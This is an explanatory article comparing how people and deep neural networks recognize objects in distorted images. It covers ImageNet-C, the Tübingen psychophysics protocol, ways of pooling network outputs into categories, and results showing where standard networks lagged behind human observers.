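# How people and neural networks generalize across types of image distortion

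## What does it mean to generalize from one image distortion to another?

Generalization across image distortions is the ability to name the object in a photograph despite an unfamiliar change to the image, such as added noise, blur or reduced contrast. Since about 2017, vision scientists have compared this ability in people and computer programs. They wanted to find out where the programs fail, and to test them as models of human vision, which several researchers had proposed they were.

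The programs are image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a score for each category on a fixed list. The category with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks, "networks" for short. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes such a network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of variable strength, called weights. Each unit combines its inputs and passes the result to other units. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many passes through labelled photographs until the scores fit the labels, so nobody has to write a rule for telling cats from dogs.

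A network with enough weights can memorize its training photographs, so researchers test it on different ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method, which is to split one collection at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then come from the same distribution, and the test set is "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) with regard to the training set. An out-of-distribution test deliberately uses images that differ systematically from the training images.

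The difference can be large even in a toy problem. Geirhos, Jacobsen and their co-authors trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures where every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. An i.i.d. test could not have exposed this, because location and shape both give the right answer there.

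Distorting photographs is a convenient way to build an out-of-distribution test because the object, and so the correct answer, stays the same. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) describe this formally as a change in the distribution of images, P(X), that leaves the probability of a label given an image, P(Y|X), unchanged. Strictly, this holds only while people can still recognize the object, which is one reason the strength of a distortion matters as much as its type.

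### ImageNet and ImageNet-C

Most of the photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures from the internet. Researchers usually use the name for the subset used in the annual ImageNet challenge from 2012 on. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, with 50,000 more for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organizers gathered candidates from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the intended object. When they checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found 5 errors. They kept the test labels secret, so researchers typically use the validation images for evaluation instead, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). The categories are much finer than those of everyday speech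 (120 of them are breeds of dog), which makes it awkward to give people the same test.

Below, "standard network" means a network trained only on these photographs, without added distortions. The first famous one was AlexNet, which won the 2012 challenge with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the five highest-scoring labels.

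ImageNet-C is a set of standard corruptions of the ImageNet validation images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) chose fifteen types of corruption and applied each at five severities, for a total of 75. There are three kinds of noise, four of blur (out of focus, frosted glass, camera motion, zoom), four of weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital changes (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). The quantity of interest is average accuracy, the average over corruptions of P(f(c(x)) = y), where f is the network, c a corruption, x an image and y its label. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst small change that an attacker could devise for one particular network.

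To score a network, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates over the five severities of a corruption, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, and average over the fifteen types. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later network widely used in this literature, scores 76.7. They also compute a relative score, which first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images from its error rates on corrupted ones. On this measure ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. It made fewer errors on corrupted images largely because it is more accurate in general (its error rate on clean images is 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%). A study can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it reports accuracy on distorted images or the accuracy lost to distortion.

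ImageNet-C is meant for testing, and Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on its fifteen corruptions because a network fitted to them would look more robust than it is. They supply four more corruptions for tuning and allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. But uniform noise looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test, so it is unclear how different two distortions must be before success on the second counts as generalization. Li and colleagues met the same difficulty with much larger training collections. They call such shifts "fuzzy" and rely on indirect evidence: whether a search of the training collection finds similar pictures, how low networks score on the test, and a statistical distance between the training and test images.

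### Weakening the signal step by step

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates measurable properties of a stimulus to what an observer can report about it. To study image distortion this way, researchers apply one type of distortion at a series of levels, from none to overwhelming, and record the percentage of correct answers at each level. With 16 categories to choose from, accuracy falls from near-perfect to about 6.25%, the rate expected from guessing.

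If the series includes a distortion of medium strength, the curve usually looks like a flattened S. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) summarized each curve by the level at which accuracy crosses 50%, estimated along a straight line between the two nearest measurements. The whole curve is still worth having. In their noise experiment, the standard network VGG-16 was more accurate than people on noise-free pictures (89.9% to 80.5%) but less accurate at a modest noise level (44.0% to 75.1%), so a test at a single level could have produced either ranking. Differences are also hard to find at the two ends of the curve, because almost everyone does well with no distortion and nobody does well with too much.

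### The distortions

In the formulas below, x is the value of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and x′ is its value after the distortion. The software sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The distortion levels come from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) unless another source is cited. That study used greyscale versions of the photographs in all but the colour experiments.

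Uniform noise adds a random number n to each pixel: x′ = x + n, where n is equally likely to fall anywhere between −w and w. The half-width w sets the level and runs from 0 to 0.9. Gaussian noise uses the same formula, but n follows a bell curve, so small changes are common and large ones rare. Hendrycks and Dietterich include it because it can appear in photographs taken in low light. Salt-and-pepper noise turns each pixel black or white with probability p, which runs from 0 to 95%, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The impulse noise in ImageNet-C is a colour version of it. All of these are white noise, which means the change to one pixel is independent of the changes to its neighbours. In correlated noise, neighbouring pixels vary together, which gives a cloudy look.

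Contrast reduction moves every pixel toward mid-grey: x′ = c·x + (1 − c)/2, with c between 1 (no change) and 0.01. At c = 0.01, all values lie between 0.495 and 0.505, so an ordinary 8-bit file has at most four distinct grey levels. In the noise experiments, the experimenters first used the same formula to cut contrast to 30%. Pixel values then ran from 0.35 to 0.65, which left room to add noise without exceeding the limits of black and white. No pixels needed clipping up to a noise level of w = 0.35, but 44.4% did at w = 0.9.

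Low-pass filtering blurs the image. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that fall off with distance along a Gaussian curve. The curve's standard deviation σ, which ranges from 1 to 40 pixels, sets the distortion level. High-pass filtering keeps the edges and fine texture that blurring removes, on a grey background. It computes x′ = x − blurred(x) + c, where x is the original image and the constant c restores the average brightness. Here a smaller σ gives a stronger distortion, because the blurred copy is closer to the original and subtracting it leaves less. The levels go from σ = 3 pixels down to 0.4, where the image is close to plain grey.

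Two of the distortions modify the striped wave patterns that add up to make any picture. These patterns range from coarse to fine and run at every orientation. Each has an amplitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where they fall). Phase noise keeps the amplitudes and shifts every phase by a random angle between −w and w. The maximum w is 180 degrees, at which point the patterns no longer line up into edges. Power equalisation keeps each picture's phases and replaces its amplitudes with the average over all the test pictures. It is either applied or not, with no levels in between.

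Rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees moves pixels without changing their values. Eidolon distortions, which come from a software toolbox by the vision scientist Jan Koenderink and colleagues, displace pieces of image structure so that the object seems to smear or dissolve. A parameter named reach, which doubles at each step from 1 to 128, sets the strength. Another, coherence, takes the values 1, 0.3 and 0 (Eidolon I, II and III); high coherence preserves local structure even where the overall layout is lost. As Geirhos and colleagues explained in 2017, eidolons are meant to evoke how objects look in peripheral vision, but people are very unlikely to have had extensive practice with such pictures.

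The remaining two distortions concern colour: conversion to greyscale, and opponent colours, which swaps each colour for its opposite while holding brightness fixed.

### Two noises with the same variance

Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look rather alike to a person, but they change pixels differently even when their variances are equal. For a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5), uniform noise between −w and +w has variance w²/3, which is 0.0133 when w = 0.2. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a fraction p of the pixels black or white, moving each by exactly 0.5, so its variance is p × 0.5² = 0.25p. The two variances are equal when p = 0.0533. Salt-and-pepper noise then moves about 5.3% of the pixels by 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged, while uniform noise can move any pixel, but by no more than 0.2.

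The two noises now match on the usual summary statistics. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.0133, and both are white, so they spread their power evenly over coarse and fine patterns. But they affect individual pixels differently. Uniform noise changes practically every pixel, by 0.1 on average and never by more than 0.2. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves 18 out of 19 pixels unchanged and erases the other one, which makes about 3,500 dots in a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

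The best remedies also differ. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours works well against uniform noise because the errors cancel, but it smears salt-and-pepper dots into their surroundings. A better method for salt-and-pepper noise is to detect the extreme values and ignore them. That doesn't help with uniform noise, where no values stand out. A network could therefore learn to handle one of these noises very well by a method that does nothing for the other, though only experiments can show whether networks do this.

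The match is exact only at mid-grey. At the ends of the 30% contrast range (x = 0.35 or 0.65), the mean squared change from salt-and-pepper noise is about 9% larger, which hardly affects the point. Equal variance also does not mean that the two kinds of noise are equally hard to see through.

### Three tests of generalization

"Generalizing to a new distortion" can refer to any of three experiments. A(S → d) denotes a network's accuracy on distortion d after training on the images in S.

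The clean-to-distorted test measures A(clean → d), the accuracy of a standard network on a distortion absent from its training. ImageNet-C is normally used this way. This test is also the closest to what people do when they view distorted photographs in an experiment, although experimenters can't control what people have seen before, and everyone has seen objects through rain and fog.

In the cross-distortion test, researchers train a specialist network on one distortion, d₁, and test it on another, d₂. The important measure is transfer, A(d₁ → d₂) − A(clean → d₂), which is the specialist's accuracy minus that of a standard network, trained on clean pictures, on the same test pictures. The specialist's accuracy alone doesn't show whether training on d₁ helped. Transfer is negative if that training made the network worse at d₂. For example, if a network trained on blur names 40% of noisy pictures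 correctly and a standard network names 50%, transfer is −10 percentage points.

The held-out test trains one network on many distortions and tests it on one left out. Its score can be compared with A(d → d), the score of a specialist network trained on the held-out distortion, which gives a lower bound on the attainable accuracy. A poor result here is stronger evidence of poor generalization than a poor result in the cross-distortion test, because a network trained on one distortion may learn a solution that works only for that distortion, which is harder when it trains on eight at once. But the result depends on how similar the held-out distortion is to those in the training set. In one of their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues left out uniform noise but kept salt-and-pepper noise in the training set, which is a different test from leaving out every kind of noise.

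In 2017 and 2018, Geirhos and his co-authors claimed that people recognize objects under most distortions better than standard networks do, with the widest gaps for noise, filtering, rotation and eidolons. They also claimed that a network trained on one distortion could outperform people on it but still fail on others, even on another type of noise that looks much the same to people. The networks of that period were trained on at most about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Wichmann and Geirhos recount that by 2021, networks trained on 14 million images or more came close to human accuracy on average. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that the best networks matched or outperformed the best human observers on six distortions designed to be absent even from very large training collections.

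## How are people and networks given the same test?

A standard network returns 1,000 probabilities for each picture and can process thousands of pictures, while a person gives a single answer, gets tired, and can't be expected to know ImageNet's finer categories. Many experiments on image distortion handle these differences with a procedure from Felix Wichmann's laboratory at the University of Tübingen, the "Tübingen protocol" for short. Wichmann's group published it in 2017, and Geirhos and colleagues used it in 2018 to test people on twelve distortion types.

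### One trial

In the 2018 experiments, the observer sat in a dark room, 123 cm from a monitor, with a chin rest to keep the head still. Each trial began with a small square at the centre of a grey screen, which showed the observer where to look. After 300 ms, a picture about 6.5 cm wide replaced it for 200 ms, followed by a patch of noise for another 200 ms. Then 16 category icons appeared for 1,500 ms, and the observer clicked the one that seemed to fit best, or guessed. The last click counted, and the next trial began on schedule whether or not the observer had answered.

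The icons stood for five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). Psychologists call these entry-level categories, because they are the names that come to people most naturally ("dog" rather than "German shepherd"). Geirhos and colleagues took their candidates from MS COCO, an image collection with 91 such categories, and used WordNet, a database that records which English nouns name kinds of other things, to find the ImageNet categories that belong to each. Only 16 categories were unambiguous and had enough pictures. With a fixed list, the experimenters also don't have to decide whether "puppy" or "wolf" is a correct answer.

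People see each image only briefly because a standard network passes information only forward, from each layer to the next. The human brain recognizes a clearly visible object in less than 200 ms, which suggests that most of the processing also happens in one forward sweep, from the eye through the visual areas. But the brain has many connections from later stages back to earlier ones, which could help refine a first impression if the image stayed on the screen.

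Removing the picture isn't enough to prevent this, because the brain can keep processing it afterwards. The noise, called a mask, gives the early stages of vision something else to process. Its spectrum is 1/f, meaning that patterns get weaker in proportion to their fineness. Photographs have much the same spectrum on average, so the mask interferes with them at every scale. Geirhos and colleagues say only that such a mask reduces feedback as far as psychophysical methods can, and they cite a critic of the argument. They also made the mask stronger for the last six experiments, multiplying its pixel values by four, so the twelve human curves don't all come from quite the same test.

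The fixed schedule can lower observers' scores, because the experimenters counted a missing answer as an error. Observers failed to click in 1.91% of trials on average, so slow responses can account for a gap of at most about two percentage points.

### From 1,000 probabilities to one of 16 answers

The experimenters convert the output of a network trained on all of ImageNet into a choice among the same 16 entry-level categories that people choose from. Only 227 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories belong to one of these 16, so the experimenters first discard the network's probabilities for the rest. A network that gives most of its probability to "violin" therefore still has to choose one of the 16, as a person would. The experimenters then pool the remaining probabilities within each of the 16 categories, and the category with the highest pooled value is the network's answer.

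The pooling can be a sum or an average, and the two can disagree. Suppose that a network receives a noisy picture of a cat, and that "dog" has 100 subclasses, "cat" 5 and "knife" 1. The numbers are invented, and no other category comes close:

| Category | Probabilities of the subclasses | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.004 for each of 100 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Cat | 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
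| Knife | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Summing gives "dog", while averaging gives "cat". The difference is greatest when the distortion leaves no trace of the object. If all 1,000 probabilities equal 0.001, the sum is 0.1 for "dog" and 0.005 for "cat", so summing always gives "dog", even though the averages are all equal.

Geirhos and colleagues summed to get their 2018 results, but later worked out that averaging is better and added the derivation to their appendix. Li and colleagues therefore average and credit the 2018 study with the idea. Geirhos and colleagues found that the choice noticeably influenced their results but did not change any of their conclusions. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) then adopted averaging for new experiments in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, so network accuracies from before and after the change are not strictly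 comparable. Summing was also used outside Tübingen, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018).

The argument for averaging comes from Bayes' rule. Write p(c|x) for the probability that the network gives to subclass c after receiving image x. Bayes' rule makes this proportional to p(x|c)·p(c), where p(c) is how common the subclass was in training. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are about equally common, so p(c) is roughly the same for all of them. In the experiment, each of the 16 categories is equally common instead. A category C with |C| subclasses has probability 1/16, which its subclasses share, so each of them has probability 1/(16·|C|). Putting this in place of p(c) and adding up the subclasses gives

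q(C|x) ∝ (1/|C|) · Σ p(c|x), summed over all c in C,

which is the average. In the example, ImageNet contains 100 times as many dogs as knives, but the test contains equal numbers. Averaging corrects for the difference.

Averaging can give odd results. If the network gives 0.5 to "collie", 0.01 to "knife" and almost nothing to the other breeds, the average for "dog" is only about 0.005 and the answer is "knife". Averaging is optimal if the network's probabilities are accurate, but under distortion they may well not be. In the 2018 experiments, the networks' outputs became more certain again at some of the higher levels of uniform noise and eidolon distortion, although the pictures contained less information.

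Another option is to replace the network's final layer with one that has 16 outputs and train that layer. Geirhos and colleagues decided against this in 2021 because the extra training involves choices of data and settings that could bias the comparison. The final layer of ShuffleNet, a small network, holds more than half of the weights, so retraining it would change most of the network. The specialist networks of 2018 avoided the problem because they had 16 outputs from the start. Their training also counted pictures from the rarer categories more heavily, which made up for the surplus of dog pictures.

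### How long should people look?

Researchers have used viewing times from 100 ms to unlimited. With unlimited viewing, observers can move their eyes, look again at an unclear detail and reason about what it might be. This measures everything a person can get out of a picture, but if people then do better than a network, it is hard to tell whether the first glance or the later reasoning gave them the advantage.

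A 100 ms display is too short for a viewer to look at a second part of the picture, but without a mask, the brain can keep processing the picture after it disappears. The Tübingen protocol shows the picture for 200 ms, then uses a mask to interrupt this later processing, so the shorter display isn't necessarily the stricter test.

Li and colleagues gave people more time in LAION-C, their 2025 test with six new distortions. People saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to answer, and the published procedure includes no mask. The researchers chose 2.5 seconds after testing different durations, to leave time for looking and thinking without making the sessions too long. Allowing this much time gives up the match with a single forward sweep but measures human ability more fully.

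Time limits mostly hold people back, so a win for people is stronger evidence than a win for a network. People who beat a network after seeing an image for 200 ms would presumably also beat it with more time, but people who lose might have won with a longer look. Geirhos and colleagues allowed for this in 2021 when they wrote that the best networks exceeded "human feedforward performance" on most of their tests. On LAION-C, networks matched or beat the best observers. That result is harder to attribute to time pressure, because those observers had more than twelve times as long to look.

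### Observers, blocks and levels

Geirhos and colleagues (2018), Geirhos and colleagues (2021) and Li and colleagues (2025) also divided the work among observers differently, as the columns below show. The 2021 column covers that study's repeat of the twelve distortions from 2018.

| | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 200 ms, then mask | 200 ms, then mask | 2.5 s |
| Observers | 3 to 6 per distortion | usually 4 per distortion | 19, each on two distortions |
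| Trials per observer and distortion | 1,120 or 1,280 | 1,120 or 1,280 | 300 |
| Same pictures for several observers | no | yes | no |
| Pooling of subclasses | sum | average | average |

Psychophysicists often prefer to test a few people, here four, on many trials each, which they call a small-N design. In an experiment with eight distortion levels, an observer who does 1,280 trials sees 160 pictures per level. At 50% correct, the standard error of that person's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 160), or about 4 percentage points. This is precise enough to plot a usable curve for each observer, and each additional observer serves as a repetition of the experiment.

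The 2021 study argues for this approach over crowdsourcing, where many people do a few trials each on their own computers. In a laboratory, experimenters can control timing to the millisecond, calibrate the monitor, fix the viewing distance and test everyone's eyesight. Online, they don't know how large the picture appears or whether participants are distracted. This control matters most for distortions such as contrast reduction, because the screen affects whether anyone can tell apart the few shades of grey that remain at 1% contrast.

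On the other hand, researchers learn little from a small group about how much people differ. The 2018 observers were all students aged 19 to 28, and one, who was also an author of the study, took part in nearly every experiment. Crowdsourcing can reach a broader range of people and cover far more pictures. It suits questions about the average person or about individual photographs, if the effect is large enough to detect despite the poorer viewing conditions.

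Whether observers see the same pictures also affects which comparisons are possible. In 2018, each observer received a separate random selection, which reduces the risk that a few unusual photographs distort the average. But researchers can check whether two people fail on the same picture only if both have seen it, which is the main reason the 2021 team collected new data for the twelve distortions. LAION-C has one human answer per picture, so researchers can compare networks with people on individual pictures, but not one person with another.

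The order of the pictures matters too. Observers in the Tübingen protocol see one distortion type per session, with its levels in random order. By the end they have seen more than a thousand pictures with that distortion, so they can get used to it. A standard network can't, because its weights stay fixed during the test. The experimenters limit learning by not telling observers which answers were right. In 2018 the observers saw only their average score after each block of 128 to 256 trials.

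Li and colleagues used different distortions for practice than for the main experiment, so that people would not adapt in advance, but then showed five blocks in a row with the same distortion. Mixing distortions from trial to trial would come closer to testing how people respond to something unexpected, but it would leave fewer trials for each distortion or require longer experiments.

The three studies fix the distortion levels beforehand, so every observer gets the same series and the results give a full accuracy curve. Some later work instead measures a recognition threshold, the level of distortion at which an observer can just name the object. A threshold can be measured for a single picture, and measuring it uses few trials at levels where everyone succeeds or everyone fails. But it reduces the accuracy curve to one number.

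Fixed levels can miss the interesting range, so the levels in LAION-C were adjusted until either people or a mid-sized network could only guess at the strongest one. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues excluded from their summary scores the easiest level and every level where people averaged less than 20% correct. For uniform noise, the 20% cutoff removed the two strongest levels. They reasoned that there is no point in comparing a network's errors with those of people who are guessing. But the cutoff also means that a network gets no credit for recognizing objects that people cannot, so the summary scores are less suitable for judging whether people or networks are more robust.

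### Is the comparison fair?

Even a careful test measures only what people and networks do, which may be a misleading guide to what they can do. Cognitive scientists call what a system does its performance and what it can do its competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, and describes competence as the internal knowledge behind a capacity and performance as the observable behaviour of a system using that knowledge. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asking how researchers can know whether a difference in behaviour reflects a deep difference in capacity or something superficial about how they ran the test.

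The Tübingen protocol removes several superficial obstacles for both people and networks. People don't have to know dog breeds, and they practise for about ten minutes to learn where the icons are. They don't get a second look at an image, which would give them an advantage over the networks. Before choosing the photographs, the 2018 team discarded the 5% whose average brightness was most unusual. Observers' eyes adapt to the brightness of the screen, so very dark or very bright pictures would have been harder for them to recognize, regardless of the distortion.

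Giving people and networks the same picture is harder than it sounds. In the first six of the twelve 2018 experiments, people saw images of 256 by 256 pixels, while the networks received only the central 224 by 224, which left out nearly a quarter of the area. Geirhos and colleagues corrected this for the other six, and the 2021 repeat used the smaller size for both.

They also noticed that the networks did better in the contrast experiment with PNG files, which lose almost no information, than with JPEG files, whose compression can leave traces. To check whether JPEG had put the networks at a disadvantage, they retested three of the observers with PNG files. People improved as well, by 2.68 percentage points on average. A change that helps the networks makes the comparison fairer only if it helps people less.

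Such details can change a study's conclusions. Earlier work had reported that generative classifiers, which build on models that can produce images, behave much more like people than ordinary classifiers do. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves* (2026) attributes most of this gain to a resizing step that slightly blurs images before they enter the generative model, rather than to the type of model. Blurring the test images also made ordinary networks much more similar to people, without any new training, and halved the gap between networks and people on the benchmark built from the 2021 data.

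People and networks also don't receive quite the same input from identical files. The 2018 pictures had about 85 pixels per degree of the observer's field of view. An eye with normal (20/20) vision resolves about 60 details per degree, so it cannot reliably separate neighbouring pixels, whereas a network receives the exact value of each one. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* includes a procedure that imitates the retina by blurring each point of an image by a different amount. The Tübingen protocol has no such step, so a network may fail because of fine detail that people never saw.

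Some of the remaining differences favour people, but at least one may favour the networks. The 2018 photographs came from the ImageNet training set, so the standard networks had already trained on the undistorted originals with their correct labels, while the observers had presumably never seen them. If the networks gained anything from this, the true human advantage was larger than the measured one. Li and colleagues used ImageNet's validation images instead.

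Another objection, made in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, is that critics of neural networks often score them against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias it calls "anthropofabulation". Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, also ask for more rigour in measuring people. The protocol does well here because it measures human accuracy under stated conditions instead of assuming it is perfect, which it isn't even for images without noise.

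The protocol can't equalize what people and networks have learned before the test. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, nobody grows up looking at photographs with scrambled phases, so people must be able to generalize to at least some distortions they have never seen. But people have also had years of practice with poor visibility, and standard networks haven't. A gap in accuracy could come from this difference in experience or from how the two process images. Separating these explanations takes experiments that change what the networks learn from, because tighter control of the display would leave the difference in experience in place.

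## Which distortions separate people from networks trained on clean photographs?

By 2017, networks seemed to have overtaken people at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, cite error rates of 5.1% for people and 3.57% for a ResNet under the ImageNet challenge's scoring rule. Most of the experiments below used networks of that generation: AlexNet (2012), VGG and GoogLeNet (2014), and ResNet (2015). These networks are now mainly of historical interest, since later networks trained on far larger datasets do much better on distorted pictures.

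In 2016, Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam of Arizona State University tested four networks on pictures with blur, noise, reduced contrast, JPEG compression or JPEG2000 compression. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* reported that blur and noise hurt performance the most. The networks may have been at fault, or the pictures may have been unrecognizable even to people, so in 2017 Dodge and Karam tested people on blurred and noisy pictures as well.

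### Blur and noise

For their first comparison, Dodge and Karam recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to tell apart ten breeds of dog, including the basenji, the dalmatian and the miniature poodle. The participants first looked through 25 clean pictures of each breed and could look at them again during the test, which had no time limit. Dodge and Karam excluded one participant, who scored 8% on clean test pictures. The others averaged 92.9% on these pictures.

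The researchers used five levels of blur, with standard deviations from 2 to 10 pixels, and five levels of Gaussian noise, with standard deviations from 40 to 200. They extended the noise range to 200 because people in a pilot test still did well at 100. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as they usually do, noise of 200 turns more than half of the pixels in a mid-grey area completely black or white.

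Dodge and Karam tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, all already trained on ImageNet. They replaced the final layer of each with one that had ten outputs and trained it on the 250 clean pictures that the participants had studied. People and networks did about equally well on clean pictures, but people did far better on distorted ones. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while noise harmed the networks more than blur did.

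Dodge and Karam also gave the networks some experience with distorted pictures by fine-tuning them, that is, by continuing their training on new pictures. They made one version for blur and another for noise. Half of the pictures in each training batch were distorted, at random levels, and half stayed clean so that the network would not get worse at clean pictures. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on distorted pictures but left it well below the human level. This was a weak test of what training can do, because it used only 25 pictures per breed. Geirhos and colleagues later trained networks from scratch on roughly a thousand times as many pictures, and those networks outperformed people on the distortion they had trained on.

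The order of the pictures may also have helped people. Each picture first appeared at its strongest distortion. If the participant named it correctly, the researchers counted all the weaker levels as correct too. If not, the picture came back later with less distortion. This kept participants from recognizing a badly distorted picture because they had already seen a clear version, but it also rewarded guessing. Someone who guesses at random among ten breeds each time has a 10% chance of being right at the strongest level, but a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being right at least once by the fifth. An attentive participant could also infer from a picture's return that the earlier answer had been wrong.

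The networks went through the same procedure, but it helped them less than it helped people. At high distortion levels, the networks without fine-tuning used only one or two labels for almost every picture. A network that always answers "dalmatian" is right about 10% of the time, however many attempts it gets. This difference doesn't affect the results at the strongest level, because neither people nor networks had yet had a second try.

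Dodge and Karam's follow-up the same year, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, replaced unlimited viewing time with 100 ms per picture. Eight people in a laboratory assigned each picture to one of eight categories from Caltech101, an older image collection. The categories, which included butterfly, elephant and flamingo, were meant to be easy, and people scored 99.3% on clean pictures. The range of distortion levels and the descending order were the same as before.

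People again did much better than VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 when the networks had trained only on clean pictures. This time, fine-tuning brought the networks close to human accuracy at most distortion levels. ResNet-50 did best on noise, while VGG-16 came closest to people on blur. People were still more accurate at the strongest distortions, where repeated guessing can't have helped them.

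It is hard to say why fine-tuning worked so much better here, because the two studies differ in viewing time, setting and categories. The short display may have lowered people's performance. Dodge and Karam point to the categories, since colour alone may be enough to identify some of these animals. They expect a larger gap with a harder set. They returned to the subject two years later in a journal article, *Human and DNN Classification Performance on Images With Quality Distortions* (2019).

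### Twelve distortions compared

Tests with only blur and noise can't show whether networks have trouble with poor pictures in general or with something particular to those two distortions. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested twelve distortions, using the 16-category task and the 200 ms display. They collected 82,880 human answers. Most of the experiments had five or six observers, but the colour experiment and the final version of the contrast experiment had only three each. The standard networks were VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

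The table groups the distortions by how far people outperformed these networks. The labels follow the researchers' description of their accuracy curves, so they show which gaps are larger but not by how much.

| Distortion | What it removes or disturbs | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Colour | Near zero |
| Opponent colours | The natural colours, but not brightness | Near zero |
| Reduced contrast | Differences between light and dark | Small |
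| Power equalisation | Each picture's own balance of coarse and fine patterns | Small |
| Phase noise | The alignment of patterns that creates edges | Small |
| Uniform noise | Faint edges and fine texture, hidden by random changes | Large |
| Low-pass filtering | Fine detail | Large |
| High-pass filtering | Coarse variation in brightness | Large |
| Rotation | The usual upright position | Large |
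| Eidolon I, II and III | The exact position of edges and parts | Large |

The amount of information a distortion destroys doesn't predict the size of the gap between people and networks. Rotation destroys none, because turning the picture back restores it completely, yet its gap is large. The networks also didn't need any one kind of detail that people could do without. They did much worse than people both when fine detail was missing and when only fine detail was left.

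The results for rotation and the eidolons suggest that networks also have trouble when the parts of a picture are in unusual places. Crowder and Malik (2022), in *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations*, reported that people did better than networks on most kinds of scrambled picture too. However, the two authors were the only observers, and the networks had trained on the scrambled pictures.

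A small gap between people and networks can mean that both cope or that both fail. Both cope with greyscale. In the colour experiment, which Geirhos and colleagues had already reported in 2017, removing colour lowered accuracy by an average of 1.9 percentage points in people and 4.8 in three networks. The human drop was not statistically significant, but a small effect would have been hard to detect with three observers. Both fail with the strongest phase noise, because it leaves no edges to use. Including more levels at which both fail makes the average gap look smaller.

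The choice of levels also affects the ranking in other ways. Power equalisation is either on or off, so the experimenters couldn't look for a strength at which people and networks start to differ. There is also no natural way to match a noise width of 0.1 to a number of degrees of rotation. The ranking therefore describes these distortions at these levels, and contrast or phase noise might have ranked higher with a different series.

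### How large were the gaps?

The 2017 version of the work, in which Geirhos and colleagues tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, gives exact accuracies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from people and networks at the same distortion levels. All pictures in the noise experiment had their contrast cut to 30%, including those with no added noise.

| Pictures | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
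|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 80.5 | 89.9 | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Uniform noise, width 0.1 | 75.1 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 19.3 |
| Loss, in percentage points | 5.4 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 50.7 |

This amount of noise lowered the networks' accuracy by between eight and ten times as many percentage points as it lowered people's. The noise was also fairly weak. Allowing for the reduced contrast, its standard deviation was equivalent to about 49 on the 0 to 255 scale, only a little above the weakest noise that Dodge and Karam used.

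The human advantage may have been larger than measured, because Geirhos and colleagues showed the noise levels in random order. They cite earlier work suggesting that observers do better when each level has its own block of trials. The order made no difference to the networks.

For eidolons, the gap between people and networks was widest at intermediate values of reach. At full coherence (Eidolon I) and a reach of 8, people named 75.3% of the pictures correctly, while the three networks averaged 38.3%. Lowering coherence made the pictures look quite different and reduced accuracy somewhat, but the pattern of results stayed the same. The three networks had similar scores on eidolons, though not under noise.

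The networks differed in how well they handled low contrast. At full contrast, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between about 91% and 94%, while AlexNet scored 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people did, but VGG-16 did not. At 1% contrast, VGG-16 still scored 17.5%, while people and the other two networks were at chance.

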